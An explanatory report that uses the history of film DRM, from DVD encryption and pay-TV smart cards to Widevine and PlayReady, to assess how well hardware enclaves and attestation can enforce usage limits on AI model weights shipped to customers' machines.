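# Hardware-enforced DRM as a precedent for limiting the use of AI model weights on customers' machines

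## The common problem: enforcing rules on a machine that someone else owns

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that lets a device use a protected work only under rules set by the rights holder. Film studios and streaming services have used it for decades. AI developers have begun to sell models in a similar way. The customer receives the model as an encrypted file and runs it on its own servers, but never gets a readable copy. In both cases, a valuable file and the means of opening it are inside a machine owned by someone who might prefer to use the file without the rules. It is unclear how much of the film industry's experience applies to AI models, especially where the customer can open the machine's case.

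When a household rents a 4K film and streams it to its own television, the studio wants the film to play only on that television and only until the rental ends. MovieLabs, a research body that the six major Hollywood studios set up in 2006, publishes a specification for such devices. According to MovieLabs' *Distribution Technology*, the specification covers device binding, revocation, a secure path for the video and a root of trust in hardware. The first version dates from 2013, and MovieLabs lists the latest as August 2024. Pay-TV operators once had an easier job because they issued the set-top boxes themselves. The Broadcast Bridge's *MovieLabs Updates Enhanced Content Protection Specification* attributes one revision to demand for premium films on phones and tablets, which the video service does not control.

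In the AI case, a bank might run a proprietary language model in its own server room because it will not send client records to an outside service. Products for this kind of use exist. *Confidential AI Solutions*, a page from NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, lists Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI as using NVIDIA hardware to protect proprietary models on customers' premises.

*The Technical and Legal Dangers of Code-Based Fair Use Enforcement* (Erickson and Mulligan, 2004) describes the pattern that most commercial DRM follows, which also fits AI model weights. The work itself is encrypted, so it can travel by any route, even from one customer to another. A server elsewhere holds the key and issues a licence, which packages the key with conditions on its use. A program or chip on the customer's side then reads the conditions, decrypts the work and permits only the uses the licence allows.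 Encrypting a file and guarding a key server are ordinary engineering. The hard part is making the customer's device enforce the studio's or developer's rules while it is on the customer's premises.

### Why encryption alone is not enough

Cryptography normally protects a message between a sender and a receiver from an eavesdropper who lacks the key. In DRM, as Doctorow (2004) pointed out in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, the buyer of the film is both the receiver and the attacker. A DVD player needs the key to play the disc, so the studio has to give the buyer it distrusts the encrypted film, the method of decryption and the key.

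Doctorow concluded that DRM systems are broken within minutes or days, rarely months, but his argument establishes only that the key must be somewhere inside the device and leaves open how hard it is to extract. He also argued that hiding the key in hardware would not help, because one skilled person can extract a film and everyone else can then find it with a search engine. This second argument applies fairly well to AI models. The American research institute RAND (2024) observed in its study of model security that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

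An AI model has to be decrypted for use, just as a film does. Running one means multiplying the user's input by the model's stored numbers, and the processor needs the real values to do it. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI requires. The numbers therefore stay decrypted in the customer's machine while the model runs. Designers turn to hardware because software cannot reliably protect the numbers there. Anyone who controls the operating system can load another program that switches the protection off.

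### The vocabulary of sealed hardware

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of these numbers. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run and alter the model. According to RAND, a thief who had copied them would otherwise need only computing power and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights.

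A hardware root of trust is a secret and a small piece of logic, built into a chip, that all later security checks depend on. For example, a television's processor may leave the factory with a unique key in its silicon that no app can read. A secure element is a separate tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and does little else, like the chip on a bank card.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is an isolated part of a processor whose memory is designed to be inaccessible to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A phone can decrypt a film inside a TEE without exposing it to other apps. Confidential computing is the use of TEEs in servers, and now in AI chips, to protect data and code during processing. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre AI chip, supports it directly.

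Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives the example of a bank's system that might refuse to transact with another system unless it has confirmed that the other system is in a good state. In key release, a server checks an attestation and then sends the decryption key. For example, a developer's key server might unlock a model this way each time the customer's machine starts up.

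Revocation means refusing further keys to a device or software version that the issuer no longer trusts. If somebody finds a flaw in one version of the enclave software, the developer's server stops sending keys to machines that run that version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that otherwise an attacker can deliberately run the old, flawed version and request the key. Revocation cannot recall weights that have already leaked.

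A class break is a flaw that defeats the protection on every device of a type. For example, if all players of one brand share a key, extracting it from one player defeats the protection on all of them. Someone with physical access has the machine in their possession and can open the case and measure or replace components.

### What a developer may want to limit

A usage limit is a rule about who may use a work or model, where, when, how much, or for what purpose. Most limits an AI developer might want have a counterpart in film.

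| Limit on a model | Nearest film counterpart | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Approved machines only | Film bound to one device | Which chip is asking for the key |
| Approved software only | Certified players | Which program the chip has loaded |
| Expiry date | Rental period | The true time |
| Quota | Cap on plays or copies | A count the customer cannot reset |
| Territory | DVD region code | Where the machine is |
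| No fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) | No copying or editing | That the loaded software cannot train |
| No forbidden purposes | No public showing | What the user intends |

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. Erickson and Mulligan argued that a rule can be automated only if it reduces reliably to a yes-or-no question. Attestation directly answers one such question, whether an approved chip is running approved software. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) builds on this to propose hardware-bound licences, which would prevent a customer from moving licensed weights to another device. The same check can enforce a ban on fine-tuning, provided the approved software has no training function.

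Enforcing dates and quotas requires a clock or a counter that the customer cannot turn back. The developer can address this by issuing keys that expire quickly, but then the machine has to contact the developer periodically, and some of the customers who most want a model on their own premises also want it cut off from the internet.

Territorial limits are harder to enforce than they look. The DVD region code, as Doctorow described it, was a label on the disc that the player compared with its own list of permitted regions. The player did not check its own location, so one bought in France kept the same list when it was taken to Toronto. Attestation has much the same gap, because it identifies a chip and its software but not their location.

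Rules about purpose are the hardest to enforce on a customer's machine. A vaccine laboratory and a poisoner could send the same request about a pathogen, so whether to allow it depends on who is asking and why. Erickson and Mulligan found copyright's exceptions hard to code because they also depend on role, intent and purpose. A developer that hosts its own model can at least look for suspicious patterns of use, but it generally cannot do so on the customer's premises, because the customer is paying for privacy. In NVIDIA's published reference architecture for such installations, the model provider does not see the inputs or outputs. The developer is left with the contract, the model's trained refusals, and any filter it builds into the approved software.

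Every one of these limits also stops working if a readable copy of the model gets out. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) starts from this problem, noting that enclaves secure the place where the model runs and not the model file itself. It proposes adding a lock inside the model, on top of the hardware protection, so that the weights are useless without authorisation.

### Three ways to supply a model

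A developer can keep the model on servers it controls and sell access over the internet, publish the weights for download, or ship encrypted weights that can be decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the customer's hardware. NVIDIA's reference architecture (NVIDIA, 2026), last updated in June, compares the three options by what each protects best. The last column below lists NVIDIA's assessments.

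| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can read the customer's data | What it protects, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer | The customer and, by default, the service | The provider's intellectual property |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who downloads them | The customer | The customer's data |
| Encrypted weights on customer hardware | Nobody outside the TEE, if it holds | The customer | Both |

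The comparison comes from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware for the third arrangement, and it slightly overstates that arrangement's advantages. A hosted service can also use TEEs to protect its users from the provider. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, combines hardware attestation with published software images so that outsiders can check what it runs. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites it as a working example, but notes that customers of a hosted service can neither turn on such protection nor verify it without the provider's cooperation. NVIDIA's "both" is also conditional. A hosted service keeps the weights in another building, whereas encrypted weights on the customer's machine are protected only as long as the owner can't defeat the chip's security, so the developer depends on the chip maker's engineering.

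Releasing weights for download gives the developer almost no protection, and a developer who does so has usually accepted this. It is the baseline for the other two options, since a failed TEE leaves the developer in roughly the same position as publishing the weights, except that only one customer may have them.

### Three adversaries

Whether sealed hardware works depends on who is trying to open it. Three kinds of adversary matter here, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to settle an argument about another.

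The mildest attacker is a customer's administrator with software control, who can change the operating system, copy the disks and watch the network, but does not open the machine's case. Confidential computing exists mainly to stop such people. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, and MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American non-profit research organisation, lists the system operator first among adversaries. NVIDIA says the biggest risk for model providers is theft of the weights by the owner of the infrastructure. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), however, regards confidential computing as a useful extra layer of defence but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

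A customer with physical access can do all of that and can also take the machine apart. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that confidential virtual machines, the usual form of TEE in servers, are not designed to resist physical attacks. Cloud customers accept this because they trust Amazon or Google to guard the building. But the attestation does not reveal who operates the machine, so a remote party cannot tell a guarded data centre from a workshop. When the developer ships its model to a customer's premises, the company guarding the machine is also the one that might attack it.

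The industry states its aim in economic terms. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), in the passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, describes reducing the platform owner's access until it is not "an economically or logically viable attack". A modest obstacle may meet that standard for a film that rents for a few dollars, but may not for model weights that were very expensive to train.

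The most capable attacker is a state with a laboratory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces RAND's five-step scale, which grades attackers by their resources. An individual professional has several weeks and up to $10,000. A leading state-backed group has the equivalent of 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million, and the top operations of the most capable states have 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The scale fits the paying customer badly because, apart from insiders, its lower grades assume an attacker who starts with no access to the target organisation, whereas a customer with $10,000 to spend already has physical possession of the machine.

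To protect models from state attackers, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, which is the opposite of shipping models to customers. It recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response.

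## 1996 to 2010: software-only protection fails on players their owners control

In the mid-1990s the film studios were preparing to replace the video cassette with the DVD, and they worried about copying because digital copies, unlike copies of cassettes, do not degrade. In 1996 the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba offered the studios an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). The studios adopted it and put DVDs on sale early in 1997. By 2000 they had released more than 4,000 films on DVD in the United States, and over five million American households owned a player. These figures come from *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's ruling in a lawsuit that the studios brought after CSS failed.

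### CSS and DeCSS

The studios did not make players, so they had to trust other companies with the keys. Hundreds of manufacturers took licences, which cost only an administrative fee of about $9,200 per product category. In return, they accepted strict security requirements and agreed not to build equipment with a digital output that owners could use for copying.

As the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999), each disc held about 400 copies of the key to its film, each encrypted with a different player key. A player used its own key to decrypt one copy, then used that copy to decrypt the film. This let any licensed player play any disc, as customers expected, but it also let anyone who extracted a single player key decrypt every disc on sale. The encryption was also weak, with a key of only 40 bits, though Schneier thought the scheme would have failed even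 with a much stronger cipher.

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms analysed a licensed software player and found the CSS algorithm and keys. The three used these to write DeCSS, a small Windows program that turned a protected DVD into an ordinary video file. According to a *Wired* article excerpted in Linux Today's *The DVD Hack*, the other Windows players had encrypted their keys, but the makers of XingDVD had neglected to. Encrypting the key would probably not have protected it for long, because in Schneier's experience disguising a program delays an attacker by a couple of weeks.

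The industry had no good way to repair the damage. It could have left XingDVD's key off future discs, but then honest owners of XingDVD could not have used it to play new films. The key would also still have decrypted the discs already sold, since nobody can rewrite a pressed disc.

### What the law could and could not stop

The US Congress had already outlawed programs like DeCSS in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or distributing tools designed primarily for circumvention. Someone who does either wilfully and for profit faces a fine of up to $500,000 or five years in prison for a first offence, and double that for later ones, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002).

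The act has exemptions for reverse engineering that makes programs work together, for encryption research and for security testing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also permit circumvention for particular classes of works, but not the distribution of circumvention tools. Rights holders have contested requests for these permissions. In 2012 AACS LA, which licenses the encryption on Blu-ray discs, filed comments opposing exemptions for its own system.

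In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine, *2600*, had posted DeCSS on its website. The defendants argued that people needed such programs to make lawful use of films, and that computer code is speech. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected the first argument because Congress had considered fair use when it wrote the act. He rejected the second, holding that a government may regulate what code does even though code is also expressive. The law professor Wendy Seltzer notes that the appeals court upheld the ban on posting DeCSS and linking to it.

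The studios won in court, but DeCSS remained easy to find. While the case was pending, *2600* obeyed a preliminary order to take the program down but kept links to other sites that offered it. By July 2000 it listed nearly 500 of them. The DVD licensing body had also sued in California in 1999, naming Andrew Bunner, who had published DeCSS online, and more than 500 other defendants. The licensing body later asked the court to dismiss the case, eWEEK reported.

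Schneier had predicted this trouble in November 1999. An attacker can work anonymously, or in a country without such a law, and a conviction does not remove a program that thousands of people already have. Schneier thought legal threats could keep the tools on hackers' websites and out of free software such as Linux. The law was most effective against identifiable people and companies with something to lose. By the time of the trial, two companies had taken CSS licences to make DVD players for Linux, which was the kind of compliance the studios wanted.

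### The darknet argument

If the only trouble with CSS had been one careless licensee and a weak cipher, a better scheme might have fixed it. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers argued that the difficulty went deeper. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copied files, including file-sharing networks and discs passed between friends. Their argument has three premises:

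1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. High-bandwidth connections link the users to one another.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. A studio sells to millions of people it knows nothing about, and some of them will have the skill to defeat the protection, or somebody may leak the film before it is encrypted. After that, the premises about copying and connections imply that the film will spread, and, as Doctorow also argued, nobody else has to break the protection.

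Class breaks, in which one attack defeats every player of the same kind, matter less than one might expect. CSS was Biddle and colleagues' prime example of a system vulnerable to them. A stronger system confines the damage to one player, but that player's owner can still copy every film it plays, and one copy of each film is enough to supply other people.

The protection's value then depends mostly on how well the darknet works. Biddle and colleagues argued that even sophisticated DRM is useless if copies reach everyone instantly, while even weak DRM is highly effective if people share only within small isolated groups, because each group has to find its own way of breaking it. The cases they found interesting lie between these extremes, where slow connections or the lack of a good search engine limit the spread of copies.

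In 2000, copying a film was more trouble than most people would take to avoid paying a few dollars for a rental. The studios' expert witness took 20 to 45 minutes to decrypt the DVD of *Sleepless in Seattle* and another 10 to 20 hours to make a compressed copy with synchronized picture and sound. The expert easily found a stranger online who would swap it for *The Matrix*, but the exchange took about six hours. DVDs sold far better than the industry had hoped, even though their encryption scheme, CSS, had been broken.

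Biddle and colleagues expected the darknet to become more efficient. Courts could close services with a central index, as they had effectively closed Napster, but people would keep sharing files with friends, and popular files would spread quickly from one group to the next. They also predicted that compulsory watermark detectors in players would fail. They argued that stronger DRM could reduce sales, because a restricted song is worth less to a buyer than a free, unrestricted copy. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and price.

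The argument covers only mass-market goods. Biddle and colleagues excluded military and industrial secrets, which few people ever receive. They thought goods sold to corporations were less threatened, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. An encrypted AI model licensed to a limited number of named businesses is closer to those cases than a DVD is, so the first premise is less certain for such a model.

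### AACS and revocable keys

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) succeeded CSS and protected both HD DVD and Blu-ray, the rival high-definition formats of the mid-2000s. The specification from AACS LA (2006) carries the names of eight companies, including Intel, Microsoft, Sony and Disney. The companies could do little about the darknet but could try to limit what an attacker gained by extracting a key.

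Erickson and Mulligan describe a range of ways to encrypt a work, from using a single key that opens every copy to encrypting each copy for one recipient, perhaps for a particular processor. A disc factory cannot encrypt each copy for its buyer, because it presses thousands of identical discs before anyone knows who will buy them. The designers of AACS instead made it possible to give each player its own set of keys, according to *AACS*, a 2007 series of blog posts by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

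Playing a film required three kinds of key. A player held secret device keys, from which it could calculate a much larger set of processing keys. One of these unlocked the title key on the disc, and the title key decrypted the film. To revoke a player, disc makers changed the encryption on new discs so that that player's device keys no longer led to the title key. The revoked player could still play older discs, and other players were unaffected.

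The licensing body had to know which device keys had leaked before it could revoke them. This was simple if the attackers published the keys. The designers had also prepared for attackers who kept the device keys secret and ran a website that supplied title keys on request. The licensing body could send the site a fake disc header that only half of all players could open. Whether the site succeeded or failed, the number of suspects fell by half, so about 30 such tests would identify one player in a billion. This assumes that the attackers hold keys from only one player and answer honestly, and Princeton CITP pointed out that both assumptions could be wrong.

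### The first keys leak

Attackers began decrypting individual discs in December 2006. In January 2007 two websites offered title keys for about fifty HD DVDs, roughly a third of those then on Amazon, and at least some of the keys worked. Attackers could get title keys because WinDVD, a popular PC player, left them in the computer's memory after playing a disc, Princeton CITP reported. AACS LA confirmed that title keys had leaked but attributed the problem to "specific implementations", in a statement that Stereophile reprinted. This was accurate, since nobody had broken the encryption itself, but it did little to reassure the studios, because their films had to play on every licensed implementation.

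A worse leak came in February, when an online forum member extracted a processing key from a software player. A processing key should have been much less valuable than a device key. But because of a quirk in how AACS LA had chosen the keys for existing discs, this one could apparently decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market, according to Princeton CITP. For a few months AACS was about as exposed as CSS had been, which its designers had set out to prevent.

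In April, AACS LA responded by announcing that it had expired the keys of the affected PC players and telling their users to install a free update. The system's ability to revoke a single player did not help. The EFF, a digital rights group, complained that the measure affected everyone who used WinDVD or its competitor PowerDVD, whether or not they had ever copied a film.

Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explained why the reply had taken so long. AACS LA could issue new keys quickly, but if a player hid them the same way as before, attackers could repeat their analysis. The software companies had to restructure their programs first, and studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. AACS LA's contract also promised player makers ninety days' notice before their keys were revoked. According to CDRinfo, AACS LA had originally planned to update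 keys only once every 18 months.

The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying program to handle them. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reported that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and held it back until AACS LA had revoked all the others. AACS LA could identify and revoke that key too, but new discs would remain open to copying for months because of the notice period.

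### Why the cycle favoured the attackers

In January, before the first revocation, Princeton CITP had published a simple mathematical model of this contest. Suppose that attackers break a new player every *C* days on average, at random times, and that the value of protecting a disc declines exponentially after release, with most of it earned in the first *L* days. Once the attackers use a broken player, every existing disc loses its remaining protection, and the licensing body then revokes the player for future discs. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep roughly this share of the value that perfect protection would have given them:

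*C* / (*C* + *L*)

The formula is easy to check for a disc released when the attackers have no working player. If they break the next player after *t* days, the studio has collected a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/*L*) of the disc's protected value by then. That fraction averages exactly *C*/(*C* + *L*) over all possible waiting times.

Princeton CITP had no good data for either number, but guessed that *C* would be weeks and *L* months. If *C* is three weeks and *L* is thirteen, the studios keep 3/16 of the value, about 19 per cent. If a break took two years, they would keep about 89 per cent. In the model, attackers also do best by holding back a newly found key until enough new discs have come out. SlySoft did hold one back, but used it as soon as the old ones stopped working.

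The model is crude because it treats all attackers as one group and assumes that decrypting a disc destroys all the remaining value of protecting it, which early DVD sales contradict. Still, it shows why faster revocation could not have saved AACS, and why the studios needed players that took much longer to break. In the model, the studios lose most of the value of protection if attackers break a player every few weeks, even though AACS LA revokes each player as soon as attackers use it. In practice, revocation took about three months, and discs already sold remained permanently open to decryption.

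### Keys the owner must not be able to read

CSS and AACS used very different cryptography, but both were first broken through a program on a PC. Patching the program could not solve this. Digital Trends noted in 2007 that an unencrypted title key has to exist at some point while a software player is running, so once a vendor closes one hole, attackers can search the memory for another hole.

The industry concluded that keys must never appear in memory the owner can read. AACS LA already had contractual standards for protecting keys, called robustness rules, and it responded to the January leak by reminding licensees to follow them. The player licence from AACS LA (2022) still relies on such rules and also applies them to title keys. But a contract could not give an ordinary PC anywhere to hide a key from its owner. In 1999, Schneier had described the alternative of decrypting and displaying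 the film inside a single piece of tamperproof hardware, out of reach of the owner's debugging tools, though he expected that someone would eventually break into the hardware.

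## Keys move into hardware: smart cards, secure elements and protected video paths

Pay-television companies put keys into sealed chips before the DVD existed. From the late 1980s, satellite and cable operators gave each subscriber a smart card, a plastic card with a small computer on a single chip. The cards were an early mass-market attempt to enforce rules with hardware in customers' homes. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of a standard security engineering textbook, describes how the operators defended them against a decade of determined copying.

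### Pay-television cards

The broadcaster scrambled the picture and mixed control messages into the signal. If the subscriber had paid for the channel, the card supplied a new key about every half-second, and the set-top box used it to unscramble the picture.

The operators divided the work this way to save money. The unscrambling chip was complex and expensive to design, so they wanted to mass-produce it and leave it in homes for years. They expected attackers to target the keys, so they put those in a cheap card that they could replace by post. Replacing every set-top box after each break would have cost far more.

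Early smart cards were weak. According to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), none of the card makers' customers would pay for serious security until about 1995, so the cards relied on tiny circuits, secret designs and the scarcity of chip-testing equipment. Pay-TV cards were also unusually attractive to copy because they often all held the same secret key. Breaking into one let an attacker make any number of counterfeits, while breaking into a bank card exposed only one account.

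Demand for counterfeit cards grew in 1993, when British satellite channels began encrypting *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been watching for years. Operators usually held the rights to a film or series in only one or two countries, so they could not sell cards elsewhere. In Germany nobody could buy the programme legally, and many computer science and engineering students started looking for flaws in the operators' cards. Ireland and Canada had no law against selling counterfeit cards, so pirates could trade openly there.

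Commercial pirates bought genuine cards, extracted the contents in a laboratory and sold copies. Each time an operator issued a new card, clones appeared within months. By the middle of 1995, Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5 per cent of its revenue to pirate cards, most of them sold by mail order from Dublin. Operators could not stay ahead of the pirates by issuing cards more often. A new card cost several dollars per subscriber, and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month, so operators did not want to replace cards more than once a year.

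Between replacements, the operators used the broadcast signal to change the cards already in people's homes. Some cards left the factory with spare keys and algorithms. When clones appeared, the operators activated the spares in genuine cards, and the clones stopped working until the pirates had repeated their analysis. Operators also broadcast small programs for the cards to run. If a clone's result differed from a genuine card's, even because of a slight difference in timing, the clone produced a useless key.

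A system called Eurocrypt could also revoke a single card efficiently. Its designers arranged the subscribers' cards as the leaves of a binary tree with the master key at the top. Each card stored the group keys on the path between itself and the master key. To exclude one card, the operator sent a new master key encrypted under group keys that the excluded card did not have. A tree for ten million cards has about 24 levels, and each level required roughly two messages, so the operator could change the master key for everyone else in fewer than fifty messages. As with AACS, the operator first had to identify which card the pirates had copied.

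The operators also learned to time their countermeasures. Anderson advises letting a pirate build up a customer base before disabling the counterfeits, because by then the pirate will have driven out competitors, and the failure will destroy the pirate's reputation with future buyers. However, a pirate left alone for too long may earn enough to become a lasting problem. The operators gained by holding back a countermeasure, much as the attackers in Princeton CITP's model of AACS gained by holding back a key.

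The operators could broadcast only about ten control messages a second, too few to regularly renew millions of subscribers' permission to watch, so they mostly sent messages that disabled non-payers' cards. Some viewers blocked these messages, cancelled their subscriptions and kept watching. One attraction of the quickly expiring keys that an AI developer might issue is that permission lapses unless the developer renews it, so a customer could not keep access by blocking messages.

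Piracy declined when the operators combined better chips with legal pressure. Card makers built secret encryption circuits into the processor, so a pirate had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates to copy a card. Only a handful of laboratories could do this, and the industry gave many of them consultancy work and watched the others. It also pursued the sellers of pirate cards. Chris Cary, a British pirate, had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card. When the British authorities declined to prosecute him, Sky brought a private prosecution and won.

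Anderson attributes much of the improvement to legal action coordinated with technical measures. The law was probably more useful here than it had been against DeCSS, because a counterfeit-card business needs stock, premises and a stream of customers. The operators also had an advantage over DVD makers because they could broadcast future programmes under new keys.

### From a separate card to part of the processor

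Streaming customers watch on phones, computers and televisions they already own, rather than through cards or boxes issued by the service, so the protection has to come with the device. In the early 2000s Microsoft, Intel and other large companies formed the Trusted Computing Group to build DRM into the architecture of the PC. Anderson writes that the attempt failed for business and technical reasons, but that it led to security chips on computer motherboards, to TrustZone (the TEE in Arm processors), and eventually to Intel's SGX enclaves. Some of the technology that now protects data on servers therefore came from efforts to protect films and music.

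A TEE can also protect more than a pay-TV card could. The card had to pass each key to the set-top box, and some viewers recorded these keys and posted them online. This was only a minor nuisance in the 1990s, because few people would build the adapter needed to use the keys, but it would be a serious weakness in a device connected to the internet. A TEE in the main processor can decrypt the film itself, so the key doesn't have to leave the TEE.

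The main systems are Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay. Widevine's *Overview of Technology* reports 5 billion devices and 82 billion licences a quarter. Google charges no licence fee for DRM on compatible Android devices, but the Android Open Source Project notes that the strength of the protection depends on the device's hardware. Widevine and PlayReady therefore sort devices into levels. The entries for Widevine's security design are based on *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023).

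| Level | Where the device handles keys | Where it handles decrypted video | Usual limit on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widevine L1 | TEE | TEE | The service's best |
| Widevine L2 | TEE | Outside the TEE | Set by the service |
| Widevine L3 | Ordinary software | Ordinary software | Often 480p |
| PlayReady SL2000 | Mostly ordinary software | Mostly ordinary software | 1080p |
| PlayReady SL3000 | TEE | TEE | 4K and early releases |

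A Widevine L2 device keeps its keys in the TEE but returns the decrypted film to the ordinary part of the system for decoding. Someone who controls the operating system might not be able to read the key, but could look for the decrypted film. Widevine L1 and PlayReady SL3000 also protect the video during decoding. Microsoft's *PlayReady Hardware DRM* lists both compressed and uncompressed video among the things the hardware protects.

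SL2000 was PlayReady's original level. *Microsoft® PlayReady DRM*, a guide from the vendor ExpressPlay, describes SL2000's protection as mostly software, though some devices also use hardware for part of the cryptography. Microsoft added SL3000 in 2015 and described it as "Enhanced Content Protection", the same phrase used in MovieLabs' specification for premium films, which first appeared two years earlier.

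### Why the best picture needs the top level

Microsoft says that software versions of PlayReady are approved for 720p and 1080p, and that it developed stronger hardware protection to meet content owners' requirements for 4K and for films released to homes early. PlayReady still required SL3000 for 4K in November 2026, according to the software company Fora Soft. The video-hosting company Bunny says in its guide *What is Google Widevine CDM (Content Decryption Module)?* that services usually limit L3 devices to 480p. Google's older Widevine Classic software labelled such devices "SD only", meaning standard definition.

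This arrangement limits the damage when somebody breaks a software player. The attacker gets only a low-resolution copy, so a viewer who wants the film in 4K still has a reason to pay. The service also doesn't have to choose between weak protection and a small audience, because a household with an old laptop can still watch at a lower resolution. AACS LA did not have this option when it expired the keys of PC players in 2007.

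A service can enforce the distinction by encrypting the 4K and standard-definition versions under different keys. In PlayReady, each licence contains one key and states the minimum security level a device needs to use it. The server can give a laptop the standard-definition key and withhold the 4K key. This doesn't answer Biddle and colleagues' darknet argument, because copies from one compromised device at the highest security level can still reach everyone else.

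### Renting a 4K film, step by step

Suppose a household rents a 4K film on a streaming box plugged into its television, and the service uses PlayReady at SL3000. The sequence below mostly follows Microsoft's *License and Policies*.

1. **The box fetches the film.** It downloads encrypted segments from ordinary web servers. The film's header identifies the key that the box will need but does not contain it.
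2. **The box identifies itself.** It sends the service's licence server the header and information about the device, including a certificate that states its security level. The request has a digital signature, as Krzyzanowski (2022) shows in a Rutgers University lecture, so the server can check that it came from approved hardware.
3. **The server issues a licence.** If the household has paid and the device is not on a revocation list, the server sends the content key, encrypted so that only an approved device can recover it. With the key come the conditions: a minimum security level of 3000, a start date, an end date, a time limit that begins when the film is first played, and encryption on the HDMI cable.
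4. **The TEE checks the conditions.** It must refuse to play the film if it cannot meet a mandatory condition. The service can also mark a condition so that an older player that does not understand it must refuse, which prevents old devices from ignoring new rules.
5. **The TEE decrypts the film.** The app and the operating system handle only encrypted data, while the key and the readable video stay within the protected hardware.
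6. **The box encrypts the picture again.** It turns on HDCP, the encryption system for HDMI cables, and sends the picture to the television, which decrypts and displays it.

In a television with the streaming app built in, the picture goes straight to its own screen and the last step is unnecessary.

The end date works only if the household cannot set back the clock that the TEE checks it against. PlayReady therefore requires a trusted clock for any licence with an end date, and accepts two kinds. According to Microsoft's *Glossary and Abbreviations*, an anti-rollback clock detects when the user has set the time back. A secure clock gives the user less opportunity to set it back. Under Microsoft's requirements for SL3000, only code inside the TEE may set the secure clock, and after a reset the clock must not report a valid time until it has been set again.

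Microsoft strongly recommends a start date as well, to make turning the clock back less useful. If a rental runs from 1 to 3 December, a box whose clock shows November won't play it. But a box whose clock wrongly shows 2 December would still play it, so the start date doesn't remove the need for a trusted clock.

A service may prefer to be lenient about expiry. Apple's FairPlay, as Rafi and colleagues describe it, lets a viewer finish a rental that expires midway but not start it again. FairPlay can also limit how many devices on an account play films at once. The server assigns each device a slot, and playback stops if the device does not renew it in time. PlayReady has a comparable feature, which has run inside the TEE on SL3000 devices since version 4.2, according to Microsoft's *PlayReady Secure Stop*. Both features depend on regular contact with a server.

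HDCP is meant to stop someone from plugging a recorder into the HDMI socket and making a nearly perfect copy. If the licence requires HDCP and the attached screen does not support it, the box must block that output, though it may still play the film through another output. A service can also require a newer version of HDCP that older equipment lacks. On Windows, the TEE itself enforces these restrictions, according to Microsoft's *Hardware DRM*, so a modified app cannot simply ignore them.

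### Rules, certificates and revocation

The sequence works only if the makers of the box and its chip built them properly. Neither the studio nor the streaming service can easily check this, so both rely on a chain of contracts. Microsoft's *PlayReady Compliance and Robustness Rules* contains compliance rules, which govern what a player must do in situations such as the expiry of a licence, and robustness rules, which specify how well the maker must protect each key, clock and function against attack.

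The robustness rules classify attacks by the tools they need. At SL3000, consumer tools, professional software and any other program running outside the TEE must not be able to extract the device's secrets or the content keys. The rules require only that an attack with professional hardware tools be difficult. For several protections, including the secure clock and the decrypted video's path, Microsoft defines difficulty by what a "typical consumer" could do, even with instructions, without risking injury or serious damage to the device.

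That test is sensible for a television, but passing it is little evidence that a chip can resist a skilled engineer with a laboratory. A company that has bought an AI server can hire such an engineer, so a chip could comfortably meet a standard for protecting films and still be inadequate for protecting model weights.

Approval follows the supply chain, starting with the chip maker, which typically builds the TEE version of PlayReady and documents a security review of the hardware and firmware. The chip maker may conduct the review itself or have an independent laboratory do it. It passes the results to the television maker, which assesses the finished product and does not have to show its tests to anyone. The television can carry an SL3000 certificate only if it contains a conforming chip and meets the rules as a whole. Widevine divides the work in a similar way. At L1 the chip maker writes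 the module that decrypts the film, while at L3 Google supplies it.

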